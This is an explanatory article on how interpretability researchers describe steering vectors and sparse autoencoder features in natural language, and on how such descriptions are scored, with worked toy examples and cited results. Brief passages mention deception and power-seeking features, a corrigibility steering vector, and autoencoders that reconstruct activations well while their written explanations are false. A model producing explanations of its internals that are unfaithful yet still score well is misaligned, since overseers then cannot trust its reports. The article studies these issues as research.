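# Describing steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features in natural language

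## Activations, directions and their labels

A language model stores its intermediate results as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Describing an internal direction in natural language means taking one vector that researchers believe stands for a concept or behaviour and writing a phrase or a few sentences on what it means. This is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks compute internally. Most of the work concerns steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features. Engineers add a steering vector to a model's internal state to shift its output, for instance towards more formal prose or towards refusing a request. A sparse autoencoder feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions that a separate network has extracted from the model. A steering vector is labelled at most with the behaviour its makers intended, though it may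 also contain other things. The features in a dictionary, which can number a million, are initially identified only by index numbers.

The usual way to name a direction is to collect text that activates it and identify what the passages have in common. Newer methods insert the direction into a language model and have that model describe it. The model under study is called the subject model, and the model that receives and describes the direction is called the reader. The reader can be the subject model itself, a fine-tuned copy of it, or a different model.

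### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Later work has largely adopted the vocabulary that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses to describe this process. At each token position, a single vector called the residual stream runs from the bottom of the stack to the top. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers below have added. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays until another layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries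 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token while the model processes a particular text. (The word also has a wider sense, covering any intermediate number in a network.)

The individual entries of an activation need not mean anything by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may run at any angle to the axes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) name the two hypotheses behind this search in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that they represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using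 directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

A direction is a vector in the same space as activations. Its sign and scale both matter, because adding the vector and subtracting it push the model's state in opposite ways, and adding three times the vector pushes the state three times as far. Unlike an activation, which comes from a particular token in a document and is shaped by the words before it, a direction has no source text against which someone could check a description of it.

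Sign and scale both make directions hard to describe in words. Reversing a direction does not always reverse its meaning. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a reader to describe sparse autoencoder features and tested it on some features with the sign flipped. The reader described one feature as "lessons learned" and its flipped version as "lesson plan", which is related but hardly the opposite. The length of a steering vector means little without the size of the activations it is added to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual stream at the layers they steered and got about 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B, 772 for Gemma-2-2B and 35 for Llama-3.1-8B. A steering vector of length 10 is therefore more than a quarter of the average activation length in the Llama model but less than one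 per cent of it in the Qwen model.

### How a steering vector is made

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe a popular version called Contrastive Activation Addition. The engineer takes a set of multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour of interest and the other does not. Each question goes through the model twice, once with "(A)" appended and once with "(B)". Randomising which letter marks the behaviour keeps the letter itself out of the result. At a chosen layer L the engineer records the activation on the answer letter, subtracts one activation of the pair from the other, and averages over the set X of questions:

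v = (1/|X|) Σ [a_L(x, y₊) − a_L(x, y₋)]

Here a_L(x, y₊) is the activation for question x with the answer that shows the behaviour, and a_L(x, y₋) is the activation with the other answer. In their case study, Mayne and colleagues used 340 pairs on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and took activations from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

In a toy example, a model's residual stream has only two entries, and the steering vector is computed from two questions. On question one, the activation is (6, 3) with the answer that shows the behaviour and (5, 1) with the other, so the difference is (1, 2). On question two, the activations are (5, 2) and (6, −2), so the difference is (−1, 4). The average of the two differences is v = (0, 3). The first entry, which was large in all four activations, has cancelled out, leaving only the entry that tracked the behaviour. Adding v to a new activation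 of (5, 0) gives (5, 3), which is close to the examples that showed the behaviour. Subtracting v gives (5, −3), whose second entry is lower than in either example that did not show it.

The toy vector has length 3, while the four activations used to compute it have lengths between 5.1 and 6.7. Mayne and colleagues also found that the corrigibility vector in the real model was much shorter than ordinary activations at its layer. Scaling up a steering vector does not make it resemble an ordinary activation, because activations contain default components that are present whatever the text, and the subtraction has removed them. Steering vectors therefore differ from the inputs that tools for activations were built to take, which is one reason why splitting them into sparse autoencoder features goes wrong.

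Averaging also keeps whatever else differs consistently between the two sets of answers. If the corrigible answers in a dataset all happened to be more polite, the vector would contain politeness too. Its name would not show this, though a good description might.

Other steering vectors come from optimisation. The engineer freezes the model's weights and collects preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector until adding it makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. This procedure optimises the vector for its effect on the output, without constraining it to stay near the activations that ordinary text produces, so it can end up far from them.

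### Sparse autoencoders

With a steering vector the engineer picks the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without such a list. It is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions, and it has two steps. For an activation h with d entries,

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, turns h into a much longer list z with m entries, one for each feature in the dictionary. The function f sets most of these entries to zero; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder, in the lower line, turns z back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, which in this notation is ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty,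 penalises the total size of the entries in z, and α sets the balance between the two terms. They note that without the sparsity penalty, the network could reconstruct its input without separating it into meaningful parts.

Written out, the decoder step is a weighted sum:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m

Each w_i is a column of W_dec, the decoder direction of feature i. The matching row of W_enc is that feature's encoder direction. The autoencoder uses the encoder direction to compute how strongly the feature fires, then adds the decoder direction, scaled by that strength, to the reconstruction. Suppose a feature in the two-entry model has encoder direction (0, 1), bias −1 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). On the activation (5, 3), the encoder computes 3 − 1 = 2, so the feature fires with strength 2 and contributes (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. On (5, 0.5), the encoder computes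 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the feature contributes nothing.

Most work identifies a feature by its decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for treating a feature as a pair of encoder and decoder directions, because either may carry a meaning that the other lacks. They measured how many features line up with a coherent group of words, comparing encoder directions with the model's input embeddings and decoder directions with its output vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no decoder directions matched such a group in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. A very high share of encoder directions matched at the start, and almost none did after the first third of the model. Someone who read only the decoder directions would have concluded that the early features were meaningless. The two sides gave similar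 results in Gemma 2, which uses the same embedding matrix for input and output and whose encoder and decoder directions lie close together. How much it matters which direction a reader sees therefore depends on the model and the layer.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The largest SAE learned a feature that fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, although no one had specified that concept in advance.

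### Labels from top-activating texts

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training does not make directions interpretable, so a person or a model has to name each one afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for single neurons of GPT-2 by having GPT-4 write the explanations. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to sparse autoencoder features.

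The pipeline has changed little since. It runs the subject model over a large corpus and records how strongly the feature fires at each token. It then passes the passages with the highest values, often with a few from lower ranges, to a language model, which writes a short description called an automatic label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prints one such prompt. It contains ten documents on which the feature fired, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it did not. The instructions also tell the labelling model to consider the words before each marked token, since these often provide crucial information about what the feature detects.

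Making labels this way takes a lot of computation. As Meng and colleagues note, every new SAE needs its own pass over the corpus, its own search for top passages and its own summary for each feature. The labels also depend on the corpus, and a feature that fires on nothing in it counts as "dead" and gets no label. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that up to 29 per cent of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead. Many of these features could still fire on other inputs. When the researchers wrote prompts from the words that dead features promote in the model's output, 62 per cent of the residual-stream features they tried fired, compared with only 9 per cent of those from the MLP layers. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was a single word after the marker that opens a text.

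Labels also tend to be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a neuron from the OpenAI neuron work that fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring method barely penalized the many cases where the explanation wrongly predicted that the neuron would fire. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Meng and colleagues give a more recent example from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their labels. A feature there was labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although it always fired hardest on the word "forever".

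A more serious fault is that the evidence comes only from the input side. The top passages show when a feature fires but not how it affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on competitive business and financial text and that, when amplified, promotes the concept of war. Together, the two sides suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. The researchers also compared input-based and output-based descriptions for 100 SAE features by hand. The two were similar in 41 per cent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 per cent. In the other 46 per cent, either the output side was a more general version of the input side or each side supplied a different part of the meaning. They looked only at descriptions that had already passed tests on both input and output, so agreement in an unfiltered sample would probably be lower.

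Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied one misleading label in detail. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top passages for a certain feature supported the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement that the speaker is only an AI. The unsteered model produced such a disclaimer 87.5 per cent of the time when asked about its identity. The label suggests that amplifying the feature would produce more disclaimers. Instead, at a coefficient of +500 the model began to speak as a contemplative philosopher, and at +1,000 it produced no disclaimers. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a similar feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". The Gemma result is stronger, because only a minority of the steered texts on Qwen stayed fully coherent. It is unknown how common such switches are. A screen of 50 features on Qwen found no other coherent case, but the model's text was already degenerating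 at the strengths that changed its voice. Even so, the label accurately described when the feature fires but did not predict the effect of steering with it. Tests that use a label to predict where a feature fires cannot catch this problem, because a label for something merely correlated with the feature's role can also pass them.

### Describing a direction and describing a state

Explaining a model's internals in words can mean describing what a direction means wherever it occurs or describing the model's state at a particular token. These two tasks are easily confused. The label "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" describes a direction, but determining whether the bridge plays any part in the model's processing at the fortieth token of some conversation requires the activation at that token. The list z, computed from that activation, shows which features are active there and how strongly.

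*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines the explanation of an activation as the explanation of its SAE code z. If every decoder direction had a good label, an activation would be described by listing the labels of its active features with their strengths. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this list could have a few hundred entries per token, and it would still omit whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which was up to 35 per cent of the variance.

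A feature's strength matters as much as its label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates strongly on the bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so a weak activation may indicate only a tourist attraction. Features can also have combined effects that their separate labels don't suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three at the same coefficient could replace the recipe's content with placeholder words in grammatical sentences. By a strict count, such text appeared in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the model equally far in random directions.

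Confusing the two tasks is most harmful when the concept is alarming. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned against reading much into their existence, because a model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying. An accurate description of the deception direction is evidence that the model represents the concept. Whether the model is deceiving anyone in a given conversation depends on its state there, and even strong activity of the feature could mean only that the conversation is about deception. The reverse inference also fails. Nobody could recover the meaning of any single direction in an activation from a correct sentence about one token, such as "the user is asking about bridge tolls in San Francisco", because many different combinations of features would justify the same sentence.

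## How a description of a direction is scored

Researchers have no known correct descriptions of a model's directions to compare against, so they score a description by how well it helps a judge do a task, such as picking out the texts on which a feature fires or recognising the effect of steering with it. The judge is usually another language model, because people could not check descriptions of a million features. The tests measure different things, so a description can do well on one and badly on another.

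### Predicting where a feature fires

The oldest test, simulation, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. A model reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests in which the judge model only answers yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on more than 99.99 per cent of text, so predicting its activity is mostly a matter of predicting whether it fires at all. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, they estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost about $600 to $700 with either of their two main tests, and $3,600 or more with simulation.

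The first of these tests is detection. The judge receives the description and a set of short texts, and accepts the texts it predicts will activate the feature. Precision P is the share of accepted texts that activate the feature, and recall R is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts. Many researchers combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of text, even if it doesn't identify which word in the text activates the feature.

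Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the tokens on which a feature fires. The tester marks some tokens in each text, sometimes the ones on which the feature fires and sometimes others, and the judge says which texts are marked correctly. A description can pass by naming the right word while ignoring its context. Suppose a feature fires on "back" only where someone is retreating. Given the label "the word 'back'", the judge would find the right token in every activating text, but in detection would also accept any other text that contains the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both fuzzing and detection.

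A description's score also depends on which texts are used to test it. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Descriptions written only from the texts that activated a feature most strongly did worse on texts that activated it weakly, which would not have shown up in a test that used only the strongest texts.

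When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted their texts, fuzzing scores matched the ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection. But van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that fuzzing scores are hard to reproduce. They repeatedly scored features in two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. When they only reworded the descriptions, the shares for the two models were 0.82 and 0.93 with detection, but 0.24 and 0.27 with fuzzing. The human ratings came from a single set-up, so they do not show that features would get the same fuzzing scores in a second run.

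Detection was the steadiest of the four tests van der Ben and colleagues tried, but it had a serious weakness. When they drew a new random sample of activating texts from the same corpus, the share fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores barely changed, so a paper that reports only averages will look more reliable than it is. Detection scores are reasonable for comparing two methods on the same texts with the same judge, but they are a poor guide to which features in a dictionary are best described.

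### Writing new texts from a description

Generation scoring tests a description on text generated from it, so it needs no collection of activating texts. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) gave a model the description and asked it for a very short conversation that exhibits it. They then ran the conversation through the subject model to see whether the feature fired. The hit rate is the share of conversations in which the feature fires, however weakly, anywhere after the opening marker.

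This can reverse the result of detection, as an invented example shows. A feature fires strongly on the names of chess openings and less reliably on related things. A tester has ten texts that activate it. Six name an opening, three discuss other parts of chess, and one is a political report that calls a tax plan a gambit. The tester also has ten texts that do not activate it, four of which are about poker, bridge or other games. The two candidate labels are "strategy games" and "names of chess openings".

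| Label | Activating texts accepted | Other texts accepted | F1 | Hits in ten generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "strategy games" | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.78 | 1 |
| "names of chess openings" | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.75 | 10 |

With the broad label, the judge accepts 13 texts and is right about nine, so precision is 9/13, or 0.69, and recall is 0.9. With the narrow label, precision is 1 and recall is 0.6. The broad label therefore scores slightly higher on detection. But a model asked to write about strategy games will mostly write about poker, Go or Monopoly, and only one of its ten texts mentions an opening, while every text written from the narrow label names one.

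The broad label's lead in detection also depends on the test having equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, whereas activating texts are much rarer in ordinary text. If the tester used 1,000 non-activating texts and the judge still accepted four in ten under the broad label, it would wrongly accept 400. The broad label's F1 would then drop to 0.04, while the narrow label's would stay at 0.75.

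Pepper and colleagues found real pairs of this kind. For one feature of Llama-3.3-70B, the label "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had an F1 of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero. The label "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had an F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100 per cent. They picked such cases from 1,000 features because the disagreement was extreme, so the usual gap is smaller. They attribute the disagreement to each feature having a core of concepts that reliably activate it and a periphery of related ones that sometimes do. A broad label covers more of the periphery, while a narrow one leads the writer to produce text about the core concepts. The narrow label can therefore have a perfect hit rate and still leave out most of what the feature responds to.

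Hit rate also lacks comparison texts, so a feature that fires on commas would give nearly any label a high score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed this in their version of the test by having a model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. Because any margin is enough, a barely relevant description can pass as well as an exact one.

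Some methods generate several candidate descriptions and keep the one that scores best, so part of its score is luck. Pepper and colleagues therefore scored the chosen description again with a new random seed and reported only the second result. They also chose a description separately for each test, so the hit rate and F1 they report for a method often belong to different descriptions of the same feature.

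### Comparing a description with a known answer

Other tests start from an existing answer. In the simplest, a judge decides whether the new description agrees with an existing label. Meng and colleagues scored their reader this way against labels from Neuronpedia. Because those labels vary in quality, they first had a model rate how coherent each feature's top passages were, how specific the label was and how consistently the passages supported it. They kept only the features that passed, so the score applies to features that were easy to label. Meng and colleagues also caution that agreement does not establish correctness, because the labels are themselves inferences from top passages. A reader that corrects a label's mistake therefore scores worse than one that repeats it. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, a feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet"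 with 50 other features, and texts written from that label activated it 2 per cent of the time. Texts written from "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" activated it every time, but a judge might well mark that description as disagreeing with the label.

Detection does not carry over directly to steering vectors, because they have no encoder to define when they fire. But the people who build a steering vector know which concept they built it from, and Pepper and colleagues used this for a retrieval test with 49,637 Wikipedia topics. They made a vector for each topic by taking the model's activation on a request such as "Tell me about factorials" and subtracting the average over all topics. A separate model turned each topic's title and reference descriptions into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meaning. To score a new description,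 the tester embeds it in the same way and ranks the topics by how close their embeddings are to it. Recall@1 is the share of descriptions for which the right topic ranks first, and recall@100 is the share for which it ranks in the first hundred.

With so many topics, guessing is hopeless, and vague descriptions fail even when they are true. "A German poet of the 19th century" fits Heinrich Heine but also many others. However, retrieval checks only whether the text as a whole is close to the right topic, so a description that names Heine but gets his birthplace wrong would probably still retrieve him. If the vector also carries something its makers did not intend, a description does not score higher for mentioning it.

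In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) have a judge model read up to eight texts that a method produced for a steering vector and pick the vector's concept from a list of ten. Blind guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The difficulty of the test depends largely on the nine wrong answers. If none of them relates to food, "something about cooking" is enough to identify a vector for French pastry.

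Controls run by De Schamphelaere and colleagues make the scores easier to interpret. On 334 concepts, the judge was right 99.4 per cent of the time when it read genuine texts about the concept, which is close to the highest score any method could get. It was right 19.5 per cent of the time with texts from an untrained model that had received the vector. It was never right with texts produced for a different vector, so it was not working out the answer from the list alone.

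### Rebuilding the vector from the text

If a description captures what is in a vector, it should be possible to recover the vector from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together on this task. The first turns an activation h into text, and the second turns the text back into a vector ĥ without seeing the original. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

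FVE = 1 − error / variance

The error is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations, and the variance is the average of ‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the mean activation. If the variance is 0.5 and the error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the second model does no better than always answering with the mean. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

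A high FVE shows that the text carries information about the vector, but that information need not be in what the sentences assert. If the first model always wrote "Portugal" for passages about Peru, the second could learn to turn "Portugal" into the Peru vector, and the score would not fall. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder began its training on ordinary descriptions of text and reached an FVE of 0.70. Another began on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false and reached 0.68. A judge checked their claims against the source passages and rated 99.3 per cent of those from the autoencoder started on false descriptions implausible. Only 7.6 per cent of the other's claims were plausible, down from 21 per cent before the training on reconstruction began.

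Two explanations are possible, and both may hold. First, even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and an autoencoder trained to write only about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may have varied with the passage in a regular way that the second model learned to decode. The experiment used one small model and relatively little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61, but its claims were right far more often, at 64 per cent for claims about the theme and 24 per cent for details. So FVE is a poor guide to accuracy, even for comparing autoencoders.

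When a method produces example texts instead of descriptions, the second model is unnecessary. De Schamphelaere and colleagues run each text through the subject model, compute the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at each token, and take the highest value. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. This does not work for ordinary descriptions, because a feature that fires on "Sicilian Defence" may not fire on the phrase "names of chess openings".

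### Checking what the direction does

None of these tests changes the subject model's behaviour. The "AI self-disclaimer" label in Qwen3-1.7B correctly described when its feature fired but was misleading about the effect of steering with it. To catch such cases, a tester has to steer with the direction and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a feature's description against the model's output. They give the subject model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and amplify the feature at four strengths, which yields 12 short texts. They do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then reads the description and all three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches it. The researchers set the strengths by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities, so that no feature stands out just because they amplified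 it more.

On residual-stream features of Gemma-2, the judge picked the right set for 49 per cent of descriptions written from top-activating texts, and for about 57 per cent of those written from the tokens that the feature promotes. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Descriptions written from top-activating texts therefore contain some information about a feature's effect, but less than their scores on input tests suggest. The test works for comparing methods over thousands of features, but it is too coarse to judge a single description. A meaningless description passes a third of the time, and one that gets only the general theme right will often pass, because the two rival sets come from random features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy.

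Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, avoids the three-way choice. The tester gives a scoring model text that the subject model generated with the feature amplified, and records the probability that the scoring model assigns to the description. The tester repeats this with text from the unsteered model, and the score is the difference in log probability. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. One feature made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. A feature with a low detection or fuzzing score can therefore still have a clear meaning that is easier to describe by its effects.

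A description can also be tested by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Their autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned an upcoming rhyme on "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. The result supports the claim about the planned rhyme, but the description also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt, and the edit would have worked just as well despite this error.

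## Describing a direction as a list of tokens or features

One way to describe a direction is to compare it with a fixed set of items that already have names, such as tokens from the model's vocabulary or features from an SAE dictionary. The comparison gives a ranked list, and a person or a language model then writes a phrase that covers the top entries. The list is calculated from the direction and fixed weights, so only the summary can introduce something invented.

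### The logit lens

At the top of its stack, a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, called logits, which determine how likely each token is to come next. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying the same matrix at earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique, the logit lens, also works on a direction v:

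scores = W_U v

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that adding v promotes most directly. Lengthening v multiplies every score by the same factor, which keeps the ranking the same, while negating v reverses the ranking.

Suppose the two-entry model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with the rows (0, 2) for "river", (1, 1) for "bank" and (2, 0) for "loan". For its feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, so the logit lens narrowly ranks "river" first.

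This calculation assumes that the direction reaches the output unchanged, which is roughly true for late layers. For earlier layers, the lists often consist of unrelated fragments, which fits Liu and Deng's finding that almost no early decoder directions in Llama-3.1-8B match a coherent group of output words.

### Including the response of later layers

In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) attribute many of these failures to the logit lens leaving out a direction's indirect effect. A direction added at layer 5 affects the output directly, because the residual stream carries it there. It also affects the output indirectly, because later layers take it as input and add something to the stream in response.

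Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. For every block above the feature's layer, Lee and colleagues compute a Jacobian, a matrix J that gives the approximate change in the block's output for a small change in its input. If v enters a block, the block adds Jv to the stream and v itself stays there, so (I + J)v comes out, where I is the identity matrix. Doing this for all n blocks gives

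scores = W_U (I + J_n) ⋯ (I + J_1) v

When every J is zero, this is the logit lens. Suppose one more block follows in the toy model and responds to a small change (x, y) by adding (x + y, −y). For the direction (0.6, 0.8), it adds (1.4, −0.8), so the change at the output is (2, 0). "Loan" now scores 4, "bank" 2 and "river" 0, which reverses the earlier order.

Lee and colleagues run a similar calculation from the encoder direction back towards the input. It ranks tokens by how much each would raise the feature's activation if it replaced the current input token. An SAE feature therefore gets two lists, one of tokens that make it fire and one of tokens it promotes. A steering vector gets only the second list because it has no encoder direction.

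Query Lens gave a clearer list than the logit lens for one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The logit lens returned "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram" among its top tokens, while Query Lens returned "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo". Lee and colleagues also scored lists of 25 tokens in four small models. For the input score, they collected a feature's most strongly activating tokens from at least 20 sentences and measured the share that appeared in the list. For the output score, they steered with the feature on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and counted how many were in the list.

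| Subject model | Input score, logit lens | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 3.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Each figure comes from the better of the method's two lists. The gain is large on the input side but small on the output side, where the lists still miss roughly 85 to 91 per cent of the promoted tokens, depending on the model. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the test, which gives no credit for near-synonyms, so a list can get the theme right and still score badly. Lee and colleagues also tried fixing the feature at a high value and listing the tokens whose logits rose. This is close to what the test does, but it still scored at most 13.6 per cent.

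GPT-5-nano rated the Query Lens lists as more coherent for all four models. On the output side in Qwen, for example, the average rating rose from 5.1 to 7.0 out of 10. A more coherent list is easier to summarise, but the summary may still be wrong.

The tuned lens, an older refinement of the logit lens, did no better than the logit lens on output scores. It learns a correction for each layer from whole activations. Lee and colleagues suspect that this correction does not carry over to single feature directions, which differ from activations in length and structure.

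### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobians in Query Lens come from running the model on a particular reference text, and another text would give somewhat different ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average over many texts instead. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

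J_ℓ is the average Jacobian from the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t to the final residual stream at token t′. The average is taken over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position t, and every t′ at or after t, so it includes effects on words the model might produce much later as well as on the next one. The scores for a direction v are W_U J_ℓ v. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

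Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over texts because a single text mixes the model's general disposition to mention a concept with its use of that concept in that text. Averaging keeps the general disposition, which suits a direction because a direction has no source text. The matrix also takes little data to estimate, since ten texts were enough to beat both older lenses at finding concepts that a model uses without mentioning them. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the J-lens lists are also mostly noise.

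Most of the evidence for the J-lens concerns activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the J-lens returns "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens gives each token its own direction, which is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time. The model therefore uses these token directions in its reasoning, at least in many cases.

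Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors in much the same way as the topic vectors in Pepper and colleagues' retrieval test, with 100 other concepts as the baseline. They approximated each vector as a sum of 16 J-lens token directions with positive weights, which captured only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they used this sum, and in 5 per cent when they used the rest of the vector, rescaled to the same size.

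A short token list can thus capture most of what makes a model name a concept while leaving out most of the vector. The omitted part may still affect other behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model's answers identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. The model still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A J-lens list might therefore show little of a steering vector that changes how a model writes without changing what it would report. The same is probably true of most SAE features. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of decoder directions lie close to a sparse sum of token directions, and that the others mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

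Query Lens and the J-lens both rely on approximations that hold for small changes. Engineers often add steering vectors at strengths where the model's response is no longer proportional, as with the Qwen feature that made an assistant act like a contemplative philosopher. The lists these methods produce may not describe a vector's effects at such strengths.

### Running a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder

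SAE features can describe more than tokens can, because a feature can stand for something that has no one-word name. The obvious procedure is to run the steering vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation, note which features fire and how strongly, and read their labels. Mayne and colleagues report that earlier researchers who tried this on GPT-2 XL found both relevant and irrelevant features, and that removing the irrelevant ones sometimes improved the steering.

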